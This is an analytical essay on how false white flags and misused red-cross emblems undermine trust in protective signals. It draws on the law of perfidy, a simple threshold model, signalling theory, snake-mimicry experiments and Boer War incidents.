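# How misuse erodes the credibility of protective signals and the norms they support

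## Protective signals in war and the ways they are misused

A protective signal is a sign, status or message used in war to ask an opponent not to attack. The white flag and the red cross are the best known. These signals cannot physically stop an attack. They work only if opponents believe them and choose to respect them, and anyone who uses one falsely risks making opponents less likely to do either.

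Suppose an infantryman's section has been exchanging fire with a farmhouse for ten minutes when the shooting stops and two men come out with a white sheet tied to a broom handle. If he trusts the sheet and the surrender is genuine, the fight ends. If it is a trick, someone at an upstairs window shoots his friends when they stand up to take the prisoners. If he fires, he may kill two men whom the law forbids him to attack. He has a few seconds to decide, and little to go on except the sheet and whatever he has heard about how the last surrender went.

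### What the signals ask for, and who may show them

The *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* describes the white flag, in its strict sense, as the flag of truce, reserved for people whom one side authorises to negotiate with the other. Soldiers also raise it to surrender, and a separate rule then protects them. This rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The article forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also protects anyone whom a soldier should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so a soldier cannot avoid the rule by ignoring the signs.

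The red cross signals to the enemy that medical work should be spared, and the red crescent and red crystal have the same legal standing. According to an ICRC leaflet (2007), the medical services and chaplains of armed forces may display these emblems in wartime, as may civilian hospitals and medical units with their government's express authorisation. National Red Cross societies may also wear a small version that only identifies them and does not signify protection. Apart from size, the two versions look much the same. Slim (1989), in *Protection of the red cross and red crescent emblems*, mentions writers who wanted two different symbols for that reason.

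Less familiar signs include a blue-and-white shield for cultural property, a blue triangle on orange for civil defence, and three orange circles for works such as dams. Civilians as such have no sign, so an attacker has to judge by dress and behaviour, and under Article 50 must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Ordinary clothes are therefore also a protective signal, which most people send without thinking about it.

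These marks signal protection but do not create it. Chatham House's *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026) explains that protection comes from the law, and that the emblem helps the enemy see to whom the law applies. An enemy who recognises a field hospital by other means must spare it even if it has no cross on its roof. A cross on an ammunition truck gives it no legal protection, but may well protect it in practice for as long as the enemy trusts the emblem, which makes misuse tempting.

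### Imitation, improper use, perfidy

The ICRC leaflet names three kinds of misuse, including imitation and improper use. Imitation means using a sign whose shape or colour could lead people to confuse it with a real emblem. Improper use means showing the real emblem without the right to do so, or for a purpose it does not cover. Much improper use is minor, and pharmacies are the most common offenders. It can also happen without bad intent. Slim gives the invented example of two part-time hospital doctors who drive home in a private car with a red cross on it, and a police patrol takes both the car and their armlets. They are doctors, but the law protects temporary staff of their kind only while they are on duty.

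People entitled to use the emblem can also misuse it. Chatham House notes that an ambulance crew uses the red cross improperly if it carries ammunition or able-bodied fighters under it. Article 38 of the Protocol forbids all improper use of the red cross, even if no one is harmed or deceived. For the flag of truce and the sign for cultural property, it forbids only deliberate misuse.

Under Article 37, perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by betraying his confidence in legal protection. The deceiver leads the adversary to believe that the law of war either protects him or obliges him to protect the person in front of him, and intends from the start to betray that belief. The treaty's examples are a feigned truce or surrender, feigned wounds, feigned civilian status, and the false use of United Nations or neutral signs and uniforms. The trick at the farmhouse meets the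 whole definition once a bullet from the upstairs window hits somebody. The ban also applies outside the treaty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Perfidy* cites a 2005 ICRC study of customary law, which found the same rule binding in civil wars as well as wars between states.

Ordinary trickery remains lawful. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permissible ruses because they do not invite the enemy to rely on the law's protection. The cunning or deadliness of the deceit does not matter. A dummy tank can lure a column to its destruction as surely as a false surrender can. Survivors of a false surrender, however, learn to distrust surrenders and may refuse mercy to people who surrender sincerely, whereas distrust of tanks deprives nobody of mercy. *Law-of-War Perfidy* (Watts, 2014) quotes the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who drew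 a similar distinction in 1737. He allowed every deceit against an enemy except perfidy, reasoning that once one side has made the other a promise, the two are no longer enemies as far as that promise goes.

Chatham House concludes that using a falsely marked building to hide or move weapons, equipment or fighters is not perfidy, even though the deception is deliberate and the enemy holds fire because of it. The deceit protects the fighters and their weapons, but nobody has used it to kill, injure or capture an opponent, so it is improper use under Article 38. If the same fighters let a patrol walk up to the "clinic" and then open fire from its windows, they commit perfidy. Some sources use the term more broadly than the treaty does. The ICRC leaflet counts as perfidy any wartime use of the emblem to protect combatants and equipment with intent to mislead, and Slim calls weapons in an ambulance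 a perfidious act.

### How a hospital loses its protection

Every civilian hospital has the same protection as any other civilian building. Recognised medical facilities also have what lawyers call specific (or special) protection, which requires the warring parties to leave them free to work and, where feasible, to help them. A facility loses this additional protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy".

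No treaty defines that phrase. Chatham House's examples are firing from the building, sheltering able-bodied fighters, storing arms, observing troops and siting tunnel entrances there. The treaties list some things that do not count: light weapons that staff carry to defend themselves or their patients, sentries at the gate, rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and enemy soldiers among the patients. An ambulance also keeps its protection when it breaks down by accident on a bridge that an army needs, an example from *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026).

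Even a real harmful act does not end the protection immediately. The other side must first give a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and protection ends only if the warning is ignored. Chatham House says the warning should specify what is happening, where and when, since a hospital manager can do little with a general accusation. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, wounded soldiers arriving after a battle bring many mobile phones into one building, which may look like a communications unit to an enemy who tracks phones. The time allowed depends on the threat. A hidden weapons store in a quiet area allows more time than gunfire from a ward, and some military manuals require no warning from troops who are returning fire. In practice, warnings are rare. Chatham House found no report of one before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen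 or Myanmar, and considered the public warnings in Gaza too unclear about the alleged acts.

If a warning goes unheeded, the hospital becomes an ordinary civilian building in law, which an attacker may strike only if it has become a military objective. The building must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Jourdan argues that a harmful act can fail this test. His example is a hospital whose staff must hand out leaflets urging patients to enlist, which helps one army only indirectly. Chatham House gives the example of fighters in a tunnel who tap the hospital's electricity. An ICRC commentary that Jourdan quotes says it is hard to conceive of a harmful act that would not make the place a military objective, and this is surely right for a firing position. In marginal cases, however,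 the opposing force may lawfully search the building, seize what is there or cut off a transmission, but may not launch an air strike.

When a hospital becomes a military objective, usually only part of it does, such as a room where weapons are kept. The attacker must weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians, including the loss of the hospital's care. Patients keep their own protection, as do medical staff who take no part in the harmful acts. Chatham House concludes that only a very limited operation against such a hospital is likely to be lawful.

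Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who parks a tank beside a hospital to deter enemy fire violates the ban on using hospitals as shields. Chatham House thinks the ban applies, but Jourdan argues that it doesn't, because the commander moved the tank and did nothing with the hospital. On Jourdan's reading, the commander has instead violated the duty to keep the hospital out of danger, and the hospital keeps its protection. That seems the better result for staff who had no say in where the tank went, though patients are still at risk because the tank beside them remains a lawful target.

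### Why perfidy is banned, and how far the ban reaches

The traditional reason for banning perfidy is that it endangers people who later need the protective signal. The Lieber Code, the Union army's instructions in the American Civil War, called it infamous to deceive an enemy with flags of protection. Article 117, as reproduced in Iron Brigader's *Lieber Code of 1863* (2013), adds that such bad faith may be "good cause for refusing to respect such flags". According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, soldiers find it difficult to respect protected people and objects once they suspect that the enemy is abusing the protection.

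Modern law keeps the reason for the older rule but no longer imposes its sanction. Chatham House notes that if one side misuses a hospital, its opponent still has duties towards medical facilities. Someone who fights under a false white flag loses his own protection, but the next person to raise one has as much legal protection as before, though the soldier facing him may not treat him as protected.

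Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer when he wrote, makes the strongest version of the traditional argument, that a single act of perfidy can permanently compromise humanitarian dealings between two enemies. This is a claim about how people behave, but in his opening pages he supports it mostly by citing harsh old penalties, including summary death in early military codes and medieval blood feuds over knights killed by treachery. These penalties show how gravely people regarded betrayal, but they are weaker evidence of how it affected trust in later flags.

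His main argument is that over the twentieth century states turned a broad principle of good faith, which any soldier could grasp, into a technical offence better suited to lawyers and tribunals, and that the rule no longer protects the trust it was meant to protect. The Protocol's text supports his claim that the rule has narrowed. Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting confidence with intent to betray it, but prohibits only killing, injuring or capturing by that means. Perfidious use of the red cross is a grave breach, the Protocol's most serious category, only if it causes death or serious injury. The corresponding crime at the International Criminal Court leaves out capture, as the Case Matrix Network points out. The ban does not cover deception that only damages property, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

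In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023), a retired US Army lawyer, also objects that the offence depends on a result, so a person who feigns protected status but fails to hurt anyone escapes it. He would make the attempt itself unlawful. The trust argument gives him a good case, because an enemy who survives a false surrender learns to distrust white flags as much as one who loses a man to it, and is better placed to tell others.

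The legal gap is smaller than Watts's account suggests, because Article 38 still forbids misuse of the red cross and the flag of truce whatever the outcome. The gap remains when the deceiver shows no emblem. A soldier who pretends to be wounded to draw a patrol close, and whose rifle then jams, has arguably violated neither Article 37 nor Article 38, but the patrol will be slower to help the next man who appears to be wounded.

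### Belief and willingness

Misuse can lower both a protective signal's *credibility*, the degree to which those who see it believe that it is true, and *compliance*, which means acting as the rule behind the signal requires. Compliance takes willingness as well as belief. Suppose two infantrymen fire on a farmhouse showing a white sheet. One shoots because he thinks the sheet is a trick. The other thinks it is genuine but shoots anyway, because someone in the farmhouse has just killed his friend. A false surrender the week before could have led to either response, by making white flags weaker evidence of surrender or by making the soldier feel that he owes this enemy nothing. Better proof that the flag is genuine would help with the first soldier but not the second, who needs an officer to stop him.

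After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel in Afghanistan, Chatham House reports, Danish troops in the international force recommended that medics not display the emblem, since they and their patients seemed safer without it. This looks like a failure of compliance. Disbelief in the emblem alone should leave a marked vehicle in no more danger than a plain one. If the cross actually draws fire, the attackers more likely understand it and are using it to choose targets. The exception is where crosses hide weapons so often that the mark itself becomes a ground for suspicion. Chatham House adds that armed forces and medical organisations in several recent conflicts have left facilities unmarked for fear that the emblem would attract attacks.

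Outside observers find it hard to tell whether an attacker doubted a protective sign or ignored the rule behind it, because a wrecked ambulance looks the same either way. Jourdan cites a count by the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition of 1,111 incidents in 2024 that damaged or destroyed health facilities, which the coalition thinks is probably too low. The count does not show how many attackers sincerely believed that a hospital was hiding fighters, how many knew that it was not, and how many were aiming at something else. The attackers' own explanations do not settle the question either, since states regularly cite misuse to justify such attacks, and an army that ignored the rule has every reason to say that it doubted the sign.

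## How false signals lower belief in true ones

The infantryman watching the farmhouse cannot know what the two men with the sheet intend. He can only guess how often white sheets in this war have been tricks. A simple model based on that guess shows how cheats can strip protection from people who have done nothing wrong. The observer in the model is willing to obey the rule and fears only deception, so the model covers credibility and at first leaves out anger and bad faith.

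### The false-signal share and the restraint threshold

Suppose that *h* true signals and *m* false ones are on display. The *false-signal share* is the fraction that are false:

f = m / (h + m)

An observer who sees one of these signals, with nothing else to go on, can make two mistakes. He can attack someone who really is protected, at a cost to himself of G, which might be guilt or a court martial. Or he can spare a cheat, at a cost of L, which might be a friend's life. If he attacks, the chance that he is making a mistake is 1 − f, so attacking costs him (1 − f)G on average. Sparing costs him fL on average. He does better to hold back while fL is less than (1 − f)G, which rearranges to

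f < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the *restraint threshold*. If we use the invented values G = 1 and L = 9, the observer thinks falling for a trick is nine times as bad as shooting at a real surrender, and the threshold is 10%.

| True signals | False signals | False-signal share | Does the observer hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10.7% | No |
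| 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% | Yes |
| 500 | 60 | 10.7% | No |
| 1,000 | 24 (inspectors have removed 80% of 120) | 2.3% | Yes |

With 120 false signals alongside 1,000 true ones, 89% of the signals are still true. But the observer attacks everyone who signals, because his average loss is now 0.96 if he spares a signaler and 0.89 if he attacks.

Restraint can fail even if no one new cheats. With 60 false signals, it fails once the number of honest users drops below 540. A hospital that takes down its cross for fear of drawing fire may well make itself safer, but it also raises the share of the remaining crosses that are false.

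The threshold depends on the observer's circumstances. If his army reliably punishes soldiers who shoot people trying to surrender, G might rise from 1 to 3, raising the threshold to 25%. If he can take the surrender from behind armour, L might fall from 9 to 4, raising the threshold to 20%. For a frightened man in the open, with L at 19, the threshold is only 5%. A real army contains soldiers with different thresholds, so its restraint would weaken gradually as the share of false signals rose, rather than collapse suddenly as in the table.

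The share of false signals also has to be measured among the signals that observers encounter. If a country has 50 false signals and 1,000 true ones, the national share is about 5%, which looks tolerable. But if 30 of the false signals are in one valley with only 100 true ones, 23% of the signals that troops encounter there are false.

### When cheating pays

A would-be cheat has a calculation of his own. Let B be his gain if nobody detects him, P the penalty if somebody does, and c the probability of detection. Cheating pays while

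(1 − c)B > cP

If a cheater gains B = 10 when undetected and loses P = 40 when caught, a detection rate of 10% gives him an expected gain of 9 and an expected penalty of 4, so he cheats. At 20% both are 8, and above that he can expect a net loss. In general, cheating no longer brings an expected net gain once the detection rate c reaches B / (B + P).

If the penalty P is zero, cheating is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%. Inspectors who remove false crosses without punishing anyone can lower the share of false ones, as in the last row of the table, but they do not deter anyone from putting up more. Severe penalties cannot easily make up for poor detection, because if inspectors catch only one cheat in fifty, the penalty must be more than 49 times the gain to deter cheating.

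A cheat's calculation leaves out the harm to honest users. With 1,000 true signals on display, the 112th false one pushes the false share over 10%, and observers start to attack everyone who shows the signal. The person who showed it gains 10 points but ends the protection of 1,000 honest users, along with his own. The risk of losing that protection could limit cheating, but only at around the highest share of false signals that observers will tolerate, which leaves honest users with no margin. It also fails to restrain someone who needs the trick to work only once, such as a man planning a false surrender, because he gains before the news spreads.

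A computer model of signalling, loosely based on paper wasps, suggests that some cheating will survive most punishment. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, middle-caste agents could pose as high caste to scare off opponents. Eliminating this deception took extremely severe punishment and a long time. Under moderate punishment, deceivers persisted as long as there were not too many of them. Restraint can survive some cheating, because it only requires the share of deceivers to stay below a threshold that is above zero.

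### Why a cheap signal can still be honest

An ambusher can wave a white sheet as easily as someone who wants to surrender can. According to one influential theory in economics, the sheet should therefore be useless as a signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers are worth 1 to him and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

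The less productive workers will skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. By this reasoning, the infantryman learns nothing from seeing someone wave a sheet, because anyone can wave one.

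Spence was writing about people who signal too rarely to build a reputation, and he pointed out that signalling costs take the place of reputation for them. This fits the individual soldier, who probably surrenders once in his life, much better than it fits his army. The army's men will keep surrendering for as long as the war lasts, and the enemy will judge each of them partly by how those who surrendered earlier behaved.

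Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Such a message can also carry information when the two sides want some of the same things. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a receiver whose preferences differ. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when interests are identical, but talk conveys no information in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

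A genuine surrender benefits both sides, so it is not a zero-sum game, even though war looks like one. The men in the farmhouse want to live, and the infantryman would rather not storm the building. An ambusher using the same sheet wants to kill him. The infantryman does not know which of these he faces, and f is his estimate of the odds.

Even where interests conflict, honest users can send a signal without harm to themselves, as long as lying would harm the liar. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved this for two standard models in biology and illustrated it with a much simpler one. In the simple model, an animal can safely advertise any quality up to its true one, but dies if it advertises more. The threat of death keeps every animal honest, and none is harmed because none exaggerates.

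Their example from nature, which they admit is somewhat contentious, is the black bib of the male sparrow. A bigger bib marks a better fighter and takes almost no energy to grow. Other sparrows can test a bird by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack those with bigger bibs than their fighting ability warrants. A peahen has no way to test a peacock's genes before she mates, so the peacock has to carry a burdensome tail. Later work by Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, moved the theory further from the idea that honest signals have to be wasteful.

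The red cross on a hospital resembles the sparrow's bib. It is easy to display, but it stays in one place, where inspectors can walk through the wards and a government can punish whoever put it up without the right to. A white flag in a firefight is harder to test, because testing it means exposing yourself to fire. Lachmann and his co-authors expect people to fall back on costly signals in one-time encounters, when nobody can verify a claim, or when the gain from lying outweighs the likely punishment. A false surrender can meet all of those conditions at once. This may be why soldiers also ask a man to throw down his rifle and walk into the open, a risk that an ambusher would rather avoid.

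Mistakes in checking signals also matter. Lachmann and colleagues show that if receivers sometimes misread honest signals and punish the sender, honest signalling can harm the sender. An inspector who wrongly takes the cross from a genuine hospital harms its patients. He also reduces the number of honest signals, *h*, by one, which slightly raises the false-signal share for every other hospital.

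### Harmless snakes that look venomous

Biologists have run experiments with snakes that are comparable to a controlled trial of false surrenders, which no one can run. The coral snake of the southern United States is highly venomous and has rings of red, yellow and black. Several harmless kingsnakes have similar rings, and predators avoid these kingsnakes where they mistake them for coral snakes. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. In the model's terms, the coral snake's rings are a true signal and the kingsnake's are a false one.

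The biologists David and Karin Pfennig and their student William Harcombe tested whether the coral snake's rings still protect its mimics where the coral snake is absent. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), the team made about 1,200 snakes from modelling clay and put them at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, some inside the coral snake's range and some outside it. Each site had ringed snakes, plain brown snakes, and snakes with the same bright colours in lengthwise stripes. Foxes, raccoons and occasionally bears left tooth marks in the clay.

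If predators had ignored the patterns, a third of the attacks would have fallen on the ringed replicas. According to Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, the ringed replicas received about 13% of the attacks in the parts of Arizona where coral snakes live. Outside the coral snake's range, they received about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina. Predators' behaviour differed clearly even between sites on one Arizona mountainside that were no more than about three miles apart. Attacks on the ringed replicas increased gradually as coral snakes became scarcer towards the north or at higher elevations.

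Outside the coral snakes' range, predators attacked ringed snakes more often than chance would predict, so the rings were worse than useless there. The bright colours alone cannot explain this, because the striped snakes had them too. The medics in Afghanistan similarly seemed safer without a red cross, but an attacker who picks out medics knows what the cross means, while a raccoon that has never lived near coral snakes presumably does not know what the rings mean.

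*Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) tested the effect of proportions more directly than a comparison of places with and without coral snakes could. It compared Florida, where coral snakes are common, with North Carolina, where they are very rare. County records showed an average of 2.6 coral snakes for each scarlet kingsnake in Florida and 0.4 in North Carolina. The researchers put out 300 clay snakes in each state: close copies of the coral snake, poor copies with too much red and too little black, and plain brown ones. Only the close copies still gave protection in North Carolina, where they received an average of 12.5% of the attacks at each site, compared with 41% for the poor copies.

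The Florida half of the experiment is much weaker. The theory predicts that even poor copies should be safe there. Predators did attack good and poor copies equally often, but they attacked only nine snakes, and the proportions in the paper imply that all nine were ringed. This suggests that the rings did not protect them, although nine attacks are too few to show much either way.

Butterflies provide a better comparison of proportions. In *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) put out paper butterflies with clay bodies at 100 forest sites in Costa Rica and 100 in Ecuador, with 500 copies of each of two species in each country. One species is probably distasteful to birds, and the other is probably an edible mimic. In Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, birds attacked 11.2% of the mimics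 and 6.0% of the distasteful kind. In Ecuador, where the distasteful kind is much more common, birds attacked 1.8% of the mimics and 2.0% of the distasteful kind. There were so few attacks in Ecuador that the study could have missed a small difference.

When the Costa Rican birds faced many mimics, they told the two species apart, apparently by a slight difference in the white of the wings, and kept sparing the distasteful one instead of attacking everything with the pattern. The model does not allow for this response. A high share of false signals can therefore lead observers to look more closely, which is better for honest users than indiscriminate attack. Observers can do this only if there is a difference to see and they have enough time to see it.

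One harmless sea snake species near Nouméa, in New Caledonia, comes in black, banded and intermediate forms, and the banded form resembles deadly snakes. Goiran, Shine and Shine (2022), in *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes*, pulled snake-shaped lures through the water and found that fish followed black and banded ones about equally but attacked almost none of the banded ones. In 18 years of surveys, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, found that each form gained new members in years when it was unusually rare and declined when it was unusually common. One would expect this pattern if a false signal works best when few animals use it.

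These studies support the general form of the model but not its numbers. A predator's risks are the reverse of a soldier's, because wrongly attacking a coral snake can kill it, while wrongly sparing a kingsnake only means a missed meal. With G = 9 and L = 1, the threshold would be 90%, so it makes sense that good mimics in North Carolina stay fairly safe even though they outnumber coral snakes. A soldier who risks his life by trusting a sheet should stop trusting sheets much sooner.

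Predators also adjust more slowly than soldiers, who can change their minds in an afternoon. Some of the predators' caution is probably inborn, so it changes over generations and may outlast its cause. PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* describes the Sandhills of North Carolina, where no one has seen a coral snake since 1960. The kingsnakes there have since come to resemble coral snakes more closely, which puzzles even David Pfennig, a biologist who studies them.

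### Rumour, anger, pretexts and the law

The model assumes that the soldier knows f, the share of white flags that are false, but a real soldier has to estimate it from his own experience and what other people tell him. The stories he hears are not a fair sample, because the whole battalion will hear about a false surrender that kills three men, while nobody talks about forty that happen peacefully. He may believe that 15% of white flags are false when the true figure is 2%, and he decides whether to fire based on what he believes. Removing false signals will therefore not restore his restraint unless he hears that they have stopped and believes it.

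Mistaken beliefs may also be hard to correct. The employers in Spence's model learn from the people they hire, so they eventually discover most of their errors, but they learn nothing about people who have stopped applying. Similarly, a soldier who shoots at every white flag seldom finds out which surrenders were genuine, and enemies who hear about him stop surrendering.

In the model, anger lowers G. If a soldier no longer cares whether he shoots someone who is trying to surrender, his G is zero, so his threshold is also zero, and he would fire even if only one flag in a million were false. If he wants revenge, his G is negative, and he fires even when he is certain the flag is genuine. Only the record of past wars can show whether whole armies respond to violations this way.

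The model also applies poorly to a commander who wants the hospital destroyed and is looking for an excuse. One proven case of misuse anywhere will serve him as well as a hundred. Cutting the false-signal share from 10.7% to 2.3% would not change what he wants, though it would make his excuse less plausible to other people, which may have some value.

A high f is not a legal ground for attack. The threshold describes only when a self-interested observer would stop holding back. Civilians are still owed the benefit of the doubt, and hospitals are still owed a warning, even when cheating is common. If 11% of the red crosses in a district are false, a commander has good reason to look closely at the next one, but he still has no evidence against that particular hospital.

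## White flags and feigned surrender

In the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain fought two small republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, whose Boer citizens served as mounted riflemen in their ordinary clothes. Within weeks, the two sides were arguing about false white flags. Enough records of the dispute survive to compare what British commanders said they would do about white flags with what their soldiers continued to do.

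### Charges and denials in South Africa

During the first weeks of the siege of Kimberley, the town's commander, Colonel Kekewich, complained to the Boer leaders that their men were abusing the white flag. According to *White flag incidents?*, a discussion by EFV and Rob D on a Boer War forum, Martinus Steyn, president of the Orange Free State, took offence and responded in a letter of 4 November 1899 to Paul Kruger, president of the Transvaal. A Dutch newspaper printed part of the letter in January, and a pamphlet then carried it with an English translation, evidently for readers in Britain. Later in November 1899, General Methuen made a similar protest. According to the Feilding Star's *General Methuen Protests Against Boer Cowardice*, he told the Boers that it was cowardly to put a handkerchief on a rifle and then take advantage of the enemy.

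In December the Auckland Star's *Misuse of the White Flag* (1899) reprinted a more lurid account, from Natal, of fighting near Ladysmith. In that account, Boers caught on open ground raised several white flags, then shot at the British from close range when they stopped firing and walked forward. Three cavalry regiments then charged without waiting for orders, "so it is said", and cut down men who were howling for mercy. If this happened, it is the war's clearest example of a false surrender causing a massacre. But the Auckland paper took the story from a Natal newspaper, which had it from unnamed African witnesses. It is therefore better evidence of what people in New Zealand were hearing about white flags than of what soldiers did at Ladysmith.

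The best-attested accusation came from Lord Roberts, the British commander-in-chief, after the battle of Driefontein on 10 March 1900. The Otago Witness's *The Transvaal War* (1900) printed his telegram to the two presidents. He wrote that he and his staff had seen Boers abuse the white flag and the raising of hands, and that several of his officers and men had been wounded as a result. He warned that if it happened again, he would reluctantly disregard the white flag entirely. He asked his government to send copies of the telegram to the neutral powers.

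Six days after the battle, two members of Parliament asked how many British soldiers the practice had cost. George Wyndham, the under-secretary for war, declined to compile a figure. According to Hansard (1900), the record of parliamentary debates, he called it an "established fact" that many officers and men had lost their lives or their freedom this way. He added that nobody could prove individual cases without something like a judicial inquiry, which was beyond the government's power.

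Wyndham's two statements are compatible, since many reports together can establish a practice even if no single report would convince a court. But if most of the reports come from the same kind of misunderstanding, a hundred prove little more than ten. No one counted the white flags that led to peaceful surrenders either, so neither the minister nor the soldiers knew what share of white flags were false.

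Steyn's answer reached London within the fortnight. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *The Boers and the White Flag* (1900), he said that Roberts must have been mistaken and that General De la Rey, whose men stood accused, denied the charge. He also alleged that at Spion Kop, Boers were disarming soldiers who had raised a flag of truce when other British troops fired on captors and captives alike. Roberts replied that his inquiries had shown these allegations to be unfounded. Because he had himself seen what Steyn denied, he thought it undesirable to continue the correspondence. Hansard (1900) records that Arthur Balfour, who led the government in the Commons, said that as far as he knew the newspapers had printed both messages completely and accurately. There is therefore little doubt about what the two men alleged, though it remains uncertain whether they were right.

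*Neutrality as a Contested Concept in International Humanitarian Law*, a history of Red Cross workers in the war, observes that talk of "violations" and "atrocities" served both those in Britain who wanted to portray the Boers as barbarous and opponents of the war who wanted to question British conduct. EFV goes further and argues that the British needed a respectable explanation for losing battles to untrained farmers. These motives give reason to expect exaggeration, but they don't show that the accusations were false.

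### One flag, many rifles

Roberts may have accurately described what he saw but misunderstood it. *The Boer War*, a press report of the battle, says a large group of Boers raised the white flag as they retreated over open ground under shellfire. When British troops came forward to take their surrender, "another section of the enemy" fired on them repeatedly. The report calls this deliberate. But it would have looked the same from across a valley if the first group had surrendered sincerely and the second had not seen the flag or did not intend to surrender.

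Rob D explains how easily that could happen. A firing line might run for several miles, thinly held and with gaps, over ground so rough and grass so high that one group of men could not see the next. A few who feared being cut off would put up a white flag, and when the enemy walked over to them, their neighbours on either side would shoot. He doubts that anyone meant to deceive in any of the incidents he has read about. That seems too generous, as some of the cases below suggest, but his explanation fits Driefontein well. It also fits Steyn's story about Spion Kop, in which one part of the British force did not know what another was doing.

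Sometimes the flag had nothing to do with the men who were shooting. During one British advance, heavy fire came from the rocks near a farmhouse with a tablecloth flying from a broom handle on its roof. A newspaper correspondent shouted that this was white-flag treachery and wondered why the general did not shell the place. The troops found two women and three children inside, and the doors and windows faced the wrong way for anyone to have done much shooting from the house.

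The British army also had trouble with its own soldiers raising white flags without authority. When Boers captured a force of yeomanry at Lindley in 1900, one lieutenant and one corporal were responsible for raising the white flag, the war secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1901). That April the War Office ordered a court-martial for any officer or soldier who displayed a white flag in the presence of the enemy. The Spectator's *Among the special Army Orders issued by the War Office* welcomed the order and compared it to the navy's treatment of a captain who loses his ship, who must justify himself but goes free if he had no alternative. The order was still in force when the war ended (Hansard, 1903).

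Davitt's *Diary of the War*, a strongly pro-Boer account, attributes the order to the growing number of British surrenders. The order was not a response to Boer trickery, but it probably made British white flags more believable. A frightened corporal who expects a court-martial will hesitate to raise a flag that his company does not intend to honour, so the flags that do go up are more likely to represent the whole company.

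Three other incidents are harder to attribute to confusion, though none is beyond dispute. At Boshof in April 1900, Sergeant Patrick Campbell was shot as he went forward to accept the surrender of a party of Boers. In May, near Kroonstad, a small foraging party visited a farm that was flying a white flag, and its owner surrendered himself and his weapons. The party then approached a second farm that was also flying a white flag. Fifteen or sixteen Boers behind the wall let them come within 40 yards, then opened fire and killed two of them. This account comes from a telegram by Roberts, quoted by archie777 on a collectors' forum in *82903 14 may 1900 near kroonstad*. The second farm's owner said that the Boers had threatened to shoot him when he protested. He had every reason to tell the British this, but if he was telling the truth, his flag was sincere and the fighters used it against his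 will.

People still argue about the killing of Lieutenant Miers, although there were witnesses, an official inquiry and a trial. On 25 September 1901 three Boers approached a British post under a white flag and asked to speak to an officer. Miers rode out alone. After a short conversation they shot him dead and galloped away. Conan Doyle, in *The war in South Africa, its cause & conduct*, a defence of the British side, reprints the official notice and an account by a sergeant or corporal who had watched from the fort. That witness put the Boers "a good two miles off", too far to hear what anybody said. After the war the British executed a 24-year-old Boer officer, Salmon van As, for the killing. Jooste (2020), in *The white flag incident*, calls the incident highly contentious and the trial unfair. Whether this was a plain case of perfidy depends on whether the Boers planned the murder or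 raised the flag in good faith and shot Miers after a quarrel broke out during the talk.

### Whether the British stopped honouring the flag

Lord Chesham commanded the Imperial Yeomanry, Campbell's force, at Boshof. He threatened to shoot every Boer unless the man who had abused the white flag gave himself up, according to the Manawatu Standard's *White Flag Treachery* (1900). The man came forward, and the British later shot him. The newspaper mentions no trial for him, though it does mention a court-martial for another Boer whom the British shot over a different incident. Chesham's threat also covered prisoners whose own surrender may have been genuine.

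Evidence of a general change is much weaker. *Boer Abuse of the White Flag* (Star, Christchurch, 1900) includes a cable dated 26 February reporting Roberts's announcement that his troops need not accept the white flag because the Boers had violated it so often. This is hard to reconcile with his telegram two weeks later, in which he only threatened to disregard the flag if the abuse recurred. The cable may have garbled a milder warning. In any case, Roberts accepted the surrender of General Cronjé and about 4,000 men at Paardeberg on 27 February.

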